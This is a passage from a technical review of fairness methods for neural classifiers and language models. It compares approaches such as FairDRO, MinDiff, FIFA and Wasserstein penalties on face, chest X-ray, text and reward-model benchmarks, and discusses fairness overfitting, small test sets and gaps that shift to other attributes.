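FairDRO also raised accuracy in the worst-performing cell from 61.0% to 65.8%, so it did more than lower accuracy in the better-performing cells. The variant with one set of weights for all twelve cells reduced worst-cell accuracy to 45.8%.

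Some of the remaining gap is probably noise. The published gaps are all multiples of a twelfth of a point, as they would be with 100 test photos per cell, averaged over three classes and four runs. With that many photos and recall near 79%, a model that worked equally well for all four groups would still show a gap of about 8 points by chance. Averaging over runs doesn't remove this chance gap if every run uses the same test photos.

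The ranking changed on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos. Jung and colleagues trained the network to recognise blond hair, with sex as the sensitive attribute. They counted 23,060 blond women and only 1,567 blond men.

| Method | Accuracy | Classwise accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.8% | 14.2 |
| Count-based weights | 77.6% | 15.5 |
| Label bias correction | 89.0% | 6.7 |
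| Distillation | 91.0% | 4.4 |
| FairDRO | 88.0% | 2.6 |
| Lagrange multipliers | 83.2% | 1.5 |

Here the multiplier method left the smallest gap, and label bias correction, which had done little on UTKFace, more than halved the gap. Several methods also raised accuracy, because this measure counts each cell equally and so rises when a network recognises more blond men. A developer can't infer from one face task which method will do best on another.

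These results date from 2022 and 2023, and ResNet18 is a design from 2015. Methods published in 2026 by Shkabrii and colleagues and by Monnier and colleagues also made predictions on face photos more equal but less accurate. Developers now often start from much larger pretrained models, which can fit their training images more easily, so the gaps measured on those images are harder to trust.

### Gaps that return on new images

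*Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Laakom, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the fairness generalization error as the fairness gap expected on new data minus the gap on the training data. A large value means fairness overfitting, which can be far worse than ordinary overfitting. In *FIFA* (2022), Deng, Zhang and colleagues trained small image networks on CelebA and found that equalized odds worsened more than ten times as much as classification error from training to test photos.

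One cause is a problem that also affects adaptive weights. Once a network classifies every training photo correctly, there are no recall gaps in the training data, so a penalty on those gaps has nothing to reduce.

Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022) observed this in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*. They tested MinDiff, a penalty in Google's TensorFlow software that uses maximum mean discrepancy to make a network's outputs for blond men and blond women similar. They trained networks of different widths to recognise blond hair in CelebA, where only 6% of blond people are men. Width is the number of channels in the network's first block, and networks with a width of about 11 or more could fit all the training photos. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of blond men and blond women that the network missed in test photos.

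| Network | Error, no penalty | Error, with penalty | Gap, no penalty | Gap, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 5 | 4.7% | 5.5% | 48.8 | 37.1 |
| Width 64 | 5.0% | 5.4% | 42.5 | 41.6 |

The penalty helped the small network but did almost nothing for the large one. In the large network, the training loss and the training gap both reached zero after about 20,000 of 48,000 update steps, and the penalty stopped having any effect.

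Demographic parity is an exception. Fewer of the men in these photos have blond hair, proportionally, so a network that fits every label still predicts it at different rates for men and women, and a penalty on that difference continues to affect training.

Freezing a pretrained network doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. In a second experiment, Veldanda and colleagues used 4,795 training photos of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, with the background as the sensitive attribute. They froze a pretrained ResNet18, expanded its output into a chosen number of random features and trained only a linear classifier on top. With about 400 features or more, the classifier fitted all the training photos, and the penalty again made no difference.

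### Recognising thousands of people

Fairness can also fail to carry over when the network is far from perfect on its training data. In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021), Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues studied face recognition, in which each person is a class. They trained networks to tell apart 9,177 people in CelebA, then discarded the last layer and tested the networks on 1,000 other people by matching each new photo to the most similar reference photo. Because each class contains only one person, it is impossible to compare men's and women's recall within a class, so the comparison has to be between overall accuracy for men and for women.

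They added a penalty on the difference in average loss between men and women. The table gives the results for ResNet18. Gaps are men's accuracy minus women's, in percentage points.

| Penalty strength | Gap, training photos | Gap, other photos of the same people | Gap, new people | Women's accuracy, new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 7.3 | 4.6 | 88.6% |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 5.6 | 4.3 | 89.1% |
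| 1 | −1.3 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 86.9% |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 5.9% |

At a strength of 0.5, the gap disappeared on training photos but only shrank from 4.6 to 4.3 points on new people. Men's accuracy on the training photos had fallen from 97.7% to 79.7%, so a perfect fit to those photos can't explain the remaining gap. At a strength of 3, the gaps were tiny, but the network recognised almost nobody.

Cherepanova and colleagues tested whether discarding the network's last layer had removed the fairness learned in training. They restored the layer and measured accuracy on held-out photos of people in the training set, but the gap between groups was no smaller. They concluded that the network had overfitted the fairness objective.

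They also trained an adversary to remove information about sex from the features of ResNet-152, a deeper network. Beforehand, a classifier could identify a person's sex from the features 97% of the time. Altering the features of men's photos cut the accuracy gap between men and women for new people from 4.6 points to 1.8, but this was levelling down, because accuracy fell from 94.1% to 87.7% for men and from 89.5% to 85.9% for women. Altering the features of women's photos instead widened the gap to 8.4 points.

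A cruder method, mislabeling some of the men's training photos, worked better. When 30% of those photos were given the name of another man chosen at random, ResNet18's accuracy on women it had not seen in training rose from 88.6% to 89.4%, and its accuracy on unseen men fell from 93.2% to 92.4%. The same method on chest X-rays lowered performance for both sexes and did not consistently change the gap between them.

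### Chest X-rays and a very small test set

The best-known figures on fairness overfitting come from an experiment in the same paper. Cherepanova and colleagues used CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, to train a pretrained image network to detect five conditions, including fluid around the lungs. Each condition has its own yes-or-no label, so the network is trained on five binary tasks rather than one task with five classes.

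They measured performance by AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that the model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC doesn't depend on a particular threshold, so two groups can have the same AUC but very different recall at the threshold a hospital uses.

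The table gives the difference in AUC between men and women, averaged over the five conditions.

| Training | Training set (about 178,700 images) | Validation set (about 44,700) | Test set (234) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equal-loss penalty | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Equalized-odds penalty | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Demographic parity penalty | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |
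| Minimising the worse-off sex's loss | 0.052 | 0.008 | 0.049 |

Read from left to right, the first row is weak evidence of fairness overfitting, and the third row is weak evidence that a fairness penalty made it worse. The test set has only 234 images, about 129 of men and 105 of women. If 15% to 30% of them show a given condition and the AUC is about 0.82, the standard error of the sex gap for that condition is roughly 0.07 to 0.09. A model that ranked men and women equally well would then show an average gap of about 0.05 to 0.07 by chance. Ordinary training's 0.047 is no larger than that, and the 0.087 is not far above it.

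The validation set is about 190 times as large, and every method's gap there was between 0.005 and 0.011. The models did overfit in the ordinary sense, since their average AUC was about 0.95 on training images and 0.75 on validation images, but AUC fell about as much for men as for women. The X-ray experiment is therefore weak evidence of fairness overfitting, and the face-recognition results are better evidence.

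It does show that the penalties didn't reduce the measured quantity. Equal losses or equal average probabilities don't imply equal AUC, for the same reason they don't imply equal recall.

### Using held-out images for the penalty

If the training gap is uninformative, the penalty can be computed on images the network hasn't trained on. Cherepanova and colleagues did this and updated the network to reduce the penalty. On the X-rays, the test gap rose from 0.047 to between 0.054 and 0.091, depending on the penalty, though these figures are as unreliable as the others because the test set is small. On faces, with ResNet18, the gap for new people fell from 4.8 points to 4.3 at a penalty strength of 0.5 but rose to 6.0 at a strength of 1, where women's accuracy also fell by 6.8 points.

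When a penalty on held-out images directly updates all the network's weights, those images become training data, and a large network can overfit them too. Cotter and colleagues' proposal uses the held-out data only to adjust the few Lagrange multipliers, so these failures are not evidence against it.

### Stopping before the training gap vanishes

Veldanda and colleagues instead kept the network from fitting its training photos perfectly. They combined the MinDiff penalty with early stopping, with weight decay (a penalty on large network weights) or with a newer technique called flooding. Flooding sets a floor $b$ for the ordinary loss $L$ and replaces $L$ with $|L - b| + b$. When $L$ falls below $b$, the updates push it back up, so some training errors remain for the penalty to act on.

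To compare networks, they set a separate decision threshold for each sex so that the shares of blond men and blond women the network failed to identify as blond differed by at most 10 percentage points. They then measured the error on test photos.

| Training | Width 5 | Width 19 | Width 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 5.9% | 6.5% | 5.8% |
| Penalty only | 6.4% | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| Penalty and weight decay (0.001) | 5.8% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
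| Penalty and early stopping | 6.4% | 5.6% | 4.7% |
| Penalty and flooding ($b$ = 0.1) | 6.3% | 5.3% | 4.7% |

With early stopping or flooding, the largest network became the best. On the bird photos, early stopping and weight decay worked best and flooding helped little, so developers have to try several methods. Smaller batches helped only networks that were just about large enough to fit the training data.

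At width 64, stopping training early when the ordinary validation loss rose gave an error of 4.7%. Stopping when the total loss, including the penalty, rose gave 6.8%, which was worse than not stopping early at all.

All the regularised networks in the table were also trained with the penalty, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from regularisation alone. The networks aren't attribute-blind, because they use separate thresholds.

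### Wider margins for rare cells

FIFA, the method of Deng and colleagues, trains the network to have wider margins on small cells. An example's margin is the score of its true class minus the highest score among the other classes. In theory, the error on new examples from a cell grows roughly with 1/(margin × √n), where n is the cell's size, so a small cell needs a wider margin to keep this error as low as a large cell's.

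To widen a margin, FIFA subtracts a number $\Delta$ from the true class's score before computing the training loss. In the earlier age example, the scores were 2, 1 and 0, and the loss for a young person was 0.41. With $\Delta = 1$, the scores become 1, 1 and 0 and the loss rises to 0.86, so the network has to raise the score for "young" by another point to bring the loss back to 0.41. When the model is in use, nothing is subtracted and the model doesn't need group labels.

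For class $y$ and group $a$, the number is

$$\Delta_{y,a} = \frac{C}{\tilde{n}_y^{1/4}} + \delta_{y,a}, \qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde{n}_y}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_y}} + \alpha\sum_a \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_{y,a}}}$$

where $n_y$ and $n_{y,a}$ are the sizes of the class and the cell, and the developer sets $C$, $\alpha$ and $\delta_{y,a}$. The first part is a margin for the whole class. With $\alpha = 0$ it depends only on the size of the class, as in an earlier method called LDAM. A positive $\alpha$ widens it for classes that contain a very small cell.

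In the running example, class 2 has 480 people and class 1 has 300, so class size alone would give class 1 a 12% wider margin. But class 2 has only 30 people from group C, and with $\alpha = 1$ the difference shrinks to 2%. The second part, $\delta_{y,a}$, adds margin for particular groups. It is zero for the largest group in each class and never decreases as group size shrinks.

Deng and colleagues combined FIFA with the grid-search version of Agarwal and colleagues' reduction and trained ResNet18 to recognise blond hair in CelebA. With the tightest tolerance, 0.01, the results were:

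| Loss | Equalized-odds violation, training | Equalized-odds violation, test | Class-balanced error, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 6.7% | 20.3% | 7.7% |
| LDAM | 2.3% | 5.4% | 9.2% |
| FIFA | 5.3% | 2.8% | 10.7% |

The last column is calculated from the combined score, the average of the error and the violation. FIFA nearly removed the violation on test photos, but its error was 3 points higher than with cross-entropy. At the two looser tolerances, the violation fell from 17.9% to 3.3% and from 26.2% to 2.7%, and the error rose by 1 to 3 points.

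These figures are optimistic because Deng and colleagues chose the settings that did best on the test photos. This probably helps FIFA most, since it has more settings to try than the other two losses. When they repeated training 20 times with the chosen settings, FIFA still did much better than cross-entropy, but these runs were tested on the same photos.

Their formula covers any number of classes and groups, although the experiments use only two of each. With 28 classes and 10 groups, a developer would have to choose 252 values of $\delta_{y,a}$. Calculating them from cell size with one or two settings would be more practical, but the experiments don't test this.

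Wider margins can also backfire. Cherepanova and colleagues more than doubled the training margin for women in face recognition, from 0.35 to 0.75. These are the gaps between men's and women's accuracy for ResNet-152, in points:

| Training | Training photos | Other photos of the same people | New people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same margin for everyone | 1.1 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| Wider margin for women | 0.4 | 1.4 | 8.1 |

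The wider margin nearly closed the gap on photos of people the network had seen in training. On new people, it nearly doubled the gap, and women's accuracy fell from 90.7% to 85.7%. The network had become better at telling apart the women it was trained on, but worse at telling apart other women. FIFA's blond-hair task avoids this problem because its classes are the same in training and in use.

### What the theory adds

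Laakom and colleagues tried to explain when fairness overfitting occurs. They first measured it on COMPAS, a tabular dataset on reoffending, with sex as the sensitive attribute. Ordinary training and three fairness penalties all produced larger fairness gaps on test data than on training data, especially with few training examples. Some penalties reduced the fairness generalization error slightly, while others increased it, sometimes to twice that of ordinary training.

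They then derived upper bounds on the error. For demographic parity between two groups, the bound grows with two things. One is the mutual information between the trained weights and the training examples, which measures how much the network has memorised. The other depends on the group sizes $n_0$ and $n_1$:

$$\frac{1}{n_0+2} + \frac{1}{n_1+2}$$

With 1,000 people split evenly between two groups, the group-size factor in the bound is 0.0040. With 900 in one group and 100 in the other, it is 0.0109, which makes the bound 2.7 times as large for the same amount of memorisation. Regularisation lowers the memorisation factor, and collecting more data from the small group lowers the group-size factor.

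The mutual information with all of a network's weights is very hard to estimate, so Laakom and colleagues also derived versions of their bounds that are practical to compute. On COMPAS and Adult, the bounds followed the measured error closely. Those are small tabular problems with two groups, and a developer with a large image network would learn more from measuring the gap on a good test set than from computing a bound.

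### Gaps that move to another attribute

Only the equal-loss penalty reduced the sex gap on the X-ray test set. The gap fell most for consolidation, an abnormal filling of the air spaces in the lung, from 0.088 to 0.016. However, the differences in AUC between age groups grew. This is fairness gerrymandering, which Cherepanova and colleagues suggest is a particular risk for deep networks because their decision boundaries are flexible. Dividing 234 images by age leaves even fewer per group than dividing them by sex, so the X-ray figures alone would not be convincing.

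The face-recognition evidence is stronger. Cherepanova and colleagues compared the network with the wider margin for women to the ordinary network, and labelled skin tone by hand in the validation photos on which their answers differed. People with dark skin appeared in 6.3% of the photos that only the ordinary network got right, compared with 3.8% of those that only the wider-margin network got right. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance.

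They then tested the network on a separate set of faces labelled by ethnicity as African, Asian, Caucasian or Indian. Accuracy fell for all four groups, including by 4.6 points for Asian faces and 2.6 points for Indian faces. Asian faces already had the lowest accuracy and Indian faces the highest, so the gap between them widened from 4.5 points to 6.5. The network trained with some of the men's labels scrambled had a gap of only 3.3 points between its best and worst groups, and its accuracy on Asian faces rose from 90.2% to 91.7%.

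### Catching the failure before release

A developer can detect most of these failures by measuring the same gaps on training, validation and test images, for both the fair network and an ordinary one trained on the same split. The first check is recall on the training images, because the training gap means nothing if recall is near 100% in every cell. If the gap is much larger on validation images than on training images, regularisation or more data from the small cells may help.

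A gap that is small on validation images and large on test images has two common causes. The developer may have tried so many settings that the chosen one suits the validation images by luck, or the validation images may be too similar to the training images, as in face recognition, where both sets showed the same people. If the model will be used on new people, the developer should put all of a person's photos in the same split.

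The test set must also be large enough to show the difference. With 10,000 X-rays instead of CheXpert's 234, the standard error of the sex gap in AUC would be about 0.01 per condition. Expert labels for that many X-rays are expensive, but without them a developer can't tell whether a penalty has made the model more or less fair. For tasks with many classes, the number of images in the smallest class-and-group cell matters more than the total.

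Finally, the developer should measure gaps on attributes that the training didn't constrain, and on combinations of these with the attribute it did. A network trained to equalise results between sexes, for example, should also be checked by age and ethnicity. If the data don't record those traits, the developer can collect the images on which the fair and ordinary networks disagree, label them by hand, and see which groups gained or lost correct answers, as Cherepanova and colleagues did for skin tone.

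## What happens with text classifiers and large language models

In a face photo, the group is a trait of the person shown, but a text can belong to a group through its author or the people it describes. Data sets differ in which they record. For example, a biography is grouped by its subject's gender, and a tweet in African American English by how its author writes.

One text can also concern several groups. *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) uses a collection of social media posts in which annotators marked one comment, about hiring bias against non-white people, as concerning six of the seven ethnic groups. Methods that put each example in a single cell have no cell for such a comment. A developer can assign it to one group anyway, or give the model a separate yes-or-no output for each group.

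Training is also shorter for language models, since developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model for only a few passes through the data. Jung and colleagues trained their face classifiers for 70 passes and updated FairDRO's group weights after each one. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, for only three passes, so they updated the weights every 100 steps. That gives up to about 80 updates instead of three.

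### Toxic comments about five ethnic groups

CivilComments is a large collection of comments on online articles, and the task is to classify each comment as toxic or not. Jung and colleagues kept the 64,257 comments that mention an ethnicity and sorted them into five groups (Black, White, Asian, Latino and other). Comments that annotators had marked with several ethnicities went into the group with the highest score. The share of toxic comments ranges from 9% to 28% across the groups, so a network can lower its loss by treating the mention of some groups as a sign of toxicity.

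The table uses the same selection rule and accuracy measure as the comparison on UTKFace, with gaps in points.

| Method | Accuracy | Classwise accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.1% | 12.2 |
| Count-based weights | 76.6% | 7.8 |
| Label bias correction | 75.9% | 7.0 |
| FairBatch | 77.2% | 18.9 |
| Covariance penalty | 76.4% | 12.2 |
| HSIC penalty | Did not converge | Did not converge |
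| Distillation | 76.7% | 11.4 |
| Agarwal and colleagues' reduction | 76.4% | 9.5 |
| Lagrange multipliers | 78.0% | 10.4 |
| FairDRO | 77.7% | 7.1 |

The HSIC penalty failed because its gradients grew without limit, as did those of the penalty on the spread of cross-entropy in the FairDRO ablation. The covariance penalty had no effect on the gap. Plain count-based weights, which had done little for the face classifier, came within a point of FairDRO, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. FairBatch widened the gap, although it had narrowed it on faces.

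FairDRO's small gap looks less impressive given the accuracy in the worst cell. Jung and colleagues also tested group DRO, an earlier method that can put all the weight on the cell with the highest loss, and a version that does this separately within each class.

| Version | Accuracy | Classwise accuracy gap | Worst-cell accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.1% | 12.2 | 61.3% |
| Group DRO over all ten cells | 80.3% | 12.6 | 69.7% |
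| Group DRO within each class | 80.0% | 9.2 | 71.5% |
| FairDRO with no negative weights | 78.6% | 7.9 | 67.2% |
| FairDRO | 77.7% | 7.1 | 62.9% |

Compared with group DRO within each class (third row), the full method (last row) narrows the gap by 2 points but lowers the worst cell by almost 9 points. Its fairness advantage is therefore mostly levelling down. Group DRO within each class is the better choice for a developer who wants to miss fewer toxic comments about the worst-served group.

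### Twenty-eight occupations and two genders

The main test with many classes is Bias in Bios, a set of short biographies collected from the web. The model predicts which of 28 occupations a person has, and the groups are women and men. *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* (Leteno, Perrot and colleagues, 2025) used 257,000 biographies for training and 99,000 for testing. The test set has an average of about 1,800 biographies for each of the 56 combinations of occupation and gender, far more than in the face and X-ray tests, although rare occupations have fewer.

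They summarise the recall gaps between women and men, $g_1, \dots, g_K$, by squaring them, averaging, and taking the square root:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k^2}$$

This measure falls between the mean gap and the worst gap. In the earlier example, where only one of 28 classes had a gap (0.56), the mean was 0.02 and this measure is 0.11.

Leteno and colleagues' own method penalizes dependence between predictions and groups using optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost, called the Wasserstein distance. They measure this distance between the actual combinations of prediction and group and those that would occur if the two were unrelated. In the earlier age example, where one group's predictions split 30/45/25 and the other's 50/35/15, the distance is 0.20 under the simplest measure of cost. Closing only the gap in "young" halves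 the distance to 0.10.

Training works as follows:

1. A pretrained language model turns each biography into a list of numbers. It stays frozen throughout.
2. A small helper network learns to predict gender from those numbers, and then it is frozen too. After training on 1% of the biographies, it was right 99% of the time.
3. A second small network learns to predict the occupation.
4. A third network, the critic, receives pairs of internal features, one from the gender network and one from the occupation network. Some pairs come from the same biography, and others combine two biographies at random. The critic learns to score the two kinds of pair as differently as its limits on the weights allow, and the difference in average score estimates the Wasserstein distance.
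5. The occupation network minimises cross-entropy plus a fixed strength times that difference.

The table compares methods that train only small networks on top of a frozen model, either BERT or a newer text model built on Mistral-7B, which has about seven billion parameters.

| Training | Accuracy, BERT | Gap, BERT | Accuracy, Mistral | Gap, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.3% | 14.9 | 85.5% | 13.9 |
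| Adversarial | 81.1% | 12.7 | 84.8% | 9.7 |
| Gated network, balanced sampling | 79.4% | 9.2 | 84.4% | 7.3 |
| Wasserstein penalty | 82.4% | 11.0 | 85.2% | 10.0 |

The newer model raised ordinary accuracy by 3 points but narrowed the ordinary gap by only 1, so fairness training was still needed. The gated network had the smallest gaps, but it takes the person's gender as an extra input, so it isn't attribute-blind as it stands. The older methods improve when developers fine-tune all of BERT. Adversarial training reached 81.9% accuracy with a gap of 9.4 points, and FairBatch reached 82.2% with a gap of 10.5.

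Leteno and colleagues also trained a separate classifier to predict gender from each network's internal features. It was right 98% of the time after ordinary training and 76% after a method that pulls the features of women and men together, but that method's recall gap was 15.7 points, slightly worse than with ordinary training. The classifier was right every time on the gated network, which had one of the smallest recall gaps. Removing gender information from the features is therefore a poor substitute for measuring recall.

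The helper network allows training without gender labels for the biographies. When Leteno and colleagues trained the helper on 2,700 AI-generated descriptions of people instead, the recall gap was 11.1 points, compared with 11.0 before. Deleting gendered words from those descriptions lowered the helper's average accuracy on the biographies to 75% and raised the gap to 13.2. Adding a penalty that made the two sets of texts look alike to the helper restored its accuracy to 98% and reduced the gap to 11.3.

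The guarantee weakens quickly as the helper makes more errors. If the helper is wrong for a share $\varepsilon$ of people, the true dependence can exceed the measured one by up to $4\varepsilon$. An error rate of 1% adds at most 0.04. On the Twitter data below, the helper was wrong 11.5% of the time, so the true dependence could be up to 0.46 higher than measured, more than twice the distance in the age example.

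The Twitter task is to classify tweets as positive or negative, and the two groups are tweets in African American English and tweets in Standard American English. With ordinary training, the gap was 38.8 points and accuracy was 72.3%. The Wasserstein penalty reduced the gap to 8.6 points and raised accuracy to 75.2%, and several older methods did about as well. Accuracy probably rose because the model with ordinary training had relied on dialect to predict sentiment, and dialect was a less reliable clue in the test tweets.

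The same task shows how a score that combines accuracy and fairness can mislead. Leteno and colleagues chose the model closest to an ideal point that combines the best accuracy with the best fairness. At a very low penalty strength, this rule selected a network with a gap of 0.5 points but an accuracy of 50.4%, about the same as a coin flip. The most accurate network at that strength reached 73.0% with a gap of 31.5 points.

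### Working out which groups a post is about

Moderators often need to know who a post is about before they can judge whether it is harmful. Gupta and colleagues studied this step on its own, using a hate speech dataset with seven ethnic groups and a smaller one, HateXplain, with five. Roughly 22,000 posts in the larger dataset are about Black people, and only roughly 2,000 are about Native Americans.

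Their model has one yes-or-no output per group, on top of frozen features from DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The loss adds up the groups' errors and a penalty on the difference between every pair of groups:

$$\sum_{j} \ell_j + \lambda \sum_{j<k} (\ell_j - \ell_k)^2$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the cross-entropy for group $j$'s output, weighted so that posts about the group count as much in total as posts that aren't. Seven groups make 21 pairs, and computing them in parallel kept the extra time to about 9 seconds per pass through the data.

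They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the model's recall on posts that concern a group and its recall on posts that don't. "Equal misses" in the table is an existing penalty meant to make the model miss posts about each group at the same rate.

| Posts about | Ordinary | Equal misses | Pairwise penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 86.9% | 85.3% | 83.9% |
| Middle Eastern people | 84.9% | 84.6% | 83.4% |
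| Latinx people | 81.1% | 81.7% | 83.5% |
| Asian people | 80.3% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| White people | 75.0% | 80.4% | 82.6% |
| Pacific Islanders | 67.9% | 74.9% | 78.3% |
| Native Americans | 65.0% | 73.9% | 79.0% |
| Largest gap (points) | 21.9 | 11.4 | 5.5 |

Five of the seven groups gained, by up to 14 points, and the other two lost 3 points or less. The results on HateXplain were more mixed. The largest gap fell from 11.0 points to 5.2, and the average didn't change. But only three groups gained, each by less than 3 points, while accuracy fell by 4.3 points for posts about Asian people and 2.5 points for posts about African people.

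Gupta and colleagues argue against equalized odds for this task because it can conflict with equal accuracy when some groups come up more often than others. In their example, 100 of 200 posts concern group A and 20 of 200 concern group B. A model with 80% recall and a 30% false alarm rate for both groups is right 75% of the time about A but 71% about B. This conflict is with plain accuracy, but their experiments measure balanced accuracy, which is 75% for both groups in the example. Equalized odds always gives equal balanced accuracy, so their argument doesn't justify avoiding it when balanced accuracy is the target.

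None of these text tests combines many classes with many groups. The biographies have 28 classes and two groups, and the toxic comments have two classes and five groups. Target-group detection has many groups, but the group is itself the label, so there are no separate classes to compare within each group. If the biographies also recorded five ethnic groups, they would have 280 cells with an average of about 350 test examples each, which would be a much harder test of these methods.

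### Fine-tuned models against prompted ones

A developer can also skip training and describe the task to a large language model in a prompt, perhaps with a few worked examples. Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*, compared this with fine-tuning much smaller models. The task was to identify which of nine traits, such as race, religion or disability, a biased text attacks. They assembled 46,781 texts, about 70% of them biased, from twelve data sets and gave the fine-tuned models one yes-or-no output per trait.

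Each fine-tuned model was trained separately with the ordinary loss and with a loss that uses trait counts to give rare traits more weight. The prompted models in the table were given ten similar examples with each text. The last column is the difference, in points, between the model's highest and lowest miss rates across traits.

| Model | Biased texts missed | Unbiased texts flagged | Gap between traits |
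|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base (125 million parameters), ordinary | 8.2% | 29.9% | 49.0 |
| RoBERTa-base, weighted | 5.0% | 32.8% | 18.5 |
| DeBERTa-v2-XL, ordinary | 7.5% | 20.3% | 31.2 |
| DeBERTa-v2-XL, weighted | 4.7% | 22.5% | 20.8 |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion), ordinary | 10.8% | 25.3% | 36.7 |
| GPT-2-XL, weighted | 3.8% | 42.6% | 30.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (70 billion), prompted | 4.6% | 55.7% | 27.4 |
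| Qwen-2.5-72B (72 billion), prompted | 7.5% | 55.2% | 19.9 |

Weighting narrowed the gap for every fine-tuned model but also made them all flag more unbiased texts. The tradeoff was good for RoBERTa-base and poor for GPT-2-XL, the largest model in the group, whose gap narrowed by 7 points while its false alarms rose by 17. This is weak evidence that weighting works less well in larger models, because GPT-2 also has a different design and did worse than the others without weighting.

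The prompted models flagged more than half of the unbiased texts, but they did better than the weighted classifiers on texts that attack two traits at once. When a text attacked both gender and sexual orientation, the miss rate of Llama-3.1-70B differed by up to 16 points from its miss rate on texts attacking only one of them. The difference was 28 points for the weighted DeBERTa model and 44 for a weighted RoBERTa-large. Equalising the nine traits separately had left gaps for combinations of traits, as in fairness gerrymandering. Newer models may flag fewer unbiased texts.

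*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, but on records from the Adult, COMPAS and credit default tables written out as sentences, with two classes and two groups. Eight fairness methods for conventional classifiers were more accurate than eight prompting strategies with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and left gaps about half as large as those left by prompting. On the Adult data, conventional methods still did better on average than prompting with GPT-5 and three other large models from 2025.

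They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B on all the training records, both as recorded and after changing them to reduce bias. With the changed records, the gaps between groups were 42% to 54% smaller than with prompting and about 40% smaller than after ordinary fine-tuning, with roughly 2% lower accuracy. The largest effect was on COMPAS, where GPT-4o-mini's rates of predicting "will not reoffend" differed by 61 points between the two racial groups before fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the difference to 43 points. Weakening the correlation between race and the label in the training data reduced it to 12, and the F1 score hardly changed (67.0 to 66.4). Even so, the fine-tuned models were not significantly fairer than the conventional methods in any comparison.

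### Low-rank adaptation and the largest models

Updating every weight of a model with billions of parameters takes a great deal of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which a Microsoft team introduced in 2021, avoids this by freezing the model and training small matrices that it adds to the large ones. If $W$ is a frozen matrix with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, the model uses

$$W + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, and $r$ is small. With $d = 4{,}096$ and $r = 16$, $W$ has 16.8 million entries, and $A$ and $B$ have 131,072 between them, less than 1% as many.

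Every method described so far changes the loss or the sampling, so a developer can use any of them unchanged with LoRA. It is less clear whether they would work as well. Example weights keep their effect when a developer retrains only the last layer, but probably not with LoRA. A model with 32 layers and four adapted matrices in each would still have 16.8 million trainable parameters, many more than the 257,000 biographies. It could fit the training data perfectly, and the example weights would then lose their effect, as they do in other large networks. Early stopping and regularisation should help for the same reasons as before.

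Large models also leave memory for only small batches. A weighted loss is a sum over examples, so a developer can split a larger batch into parts and add up the gradients. A penalty such as MIFair's mutual information depends on the whole batch, so splitting the batch changes the penalty and makes it noisier. For very large models, this is a practical reason to prefer weights, or a method such as FERMI whose penalty is an average over examples.

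The studies in this section tested models far smaller than the largest ones. Jung and colleagues tested constraint methods and penalties on BERT, which has about 110 million parameters. Majumdar and colleagues tested weighted losses on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and left larger models to future work. Leteno and colleagues used a seven-billion-parameter model but kept it frozen. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model of that size and GPT-4o-mini, but they addressed fairness through the training data rather than the loss. They trained the seven-billion-parameter model on one graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory, which is too little for ordinary full fine-tuning, so they probably used LoRA or something similar. None of these studies compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, so they don't show how LoRA affects group gaps.

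### Equal average scores from reward models

Chat models need a different definition of fairness because they write answers instead of choosing a class. One place to apply it is the reward model, a network that scores answers during training. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. The reward model $r$ then learns to give the preferred answer $y_0$ a higher score than the rejected answer $y_1$ by minimising

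$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_0) - r(x, y_1)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability. The chat model then trains to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, define group fairness for reward models as a version of demographic parity. Each group has its own typical prompts. If the answers are equally good, the average reward must be the same for every group, up to a tolerance $\epsilon$:

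$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{G}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{G'}[r]\,\Big| \le \epsilon$$

Earlier tests of language models usually swapped "he" for "she" in the same prompt and compared the answers. The new definition covers groups that ask about different things and never mention who they are.

To test it, Song and colleagues grouped people by occupation, using researchers in eight fields, including physics, economics and computer science. For each field they collected 2,000 papers, turned each title into a request to write an abstract, and used the real abstract as the answer. They assumed that experts write equally good abstracts in every field. They scored the abstracts with eight reward models of up to 340 billion parameters.

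Average scores differed significantly between fields for all eight models, and for each model at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields differed. With 16,000 abstracts, even small differences are significant, so the size of the effect is more informative. Judging by the test statistics, the field accounted for 3% to 18% of the variation in scores, depending on the model.

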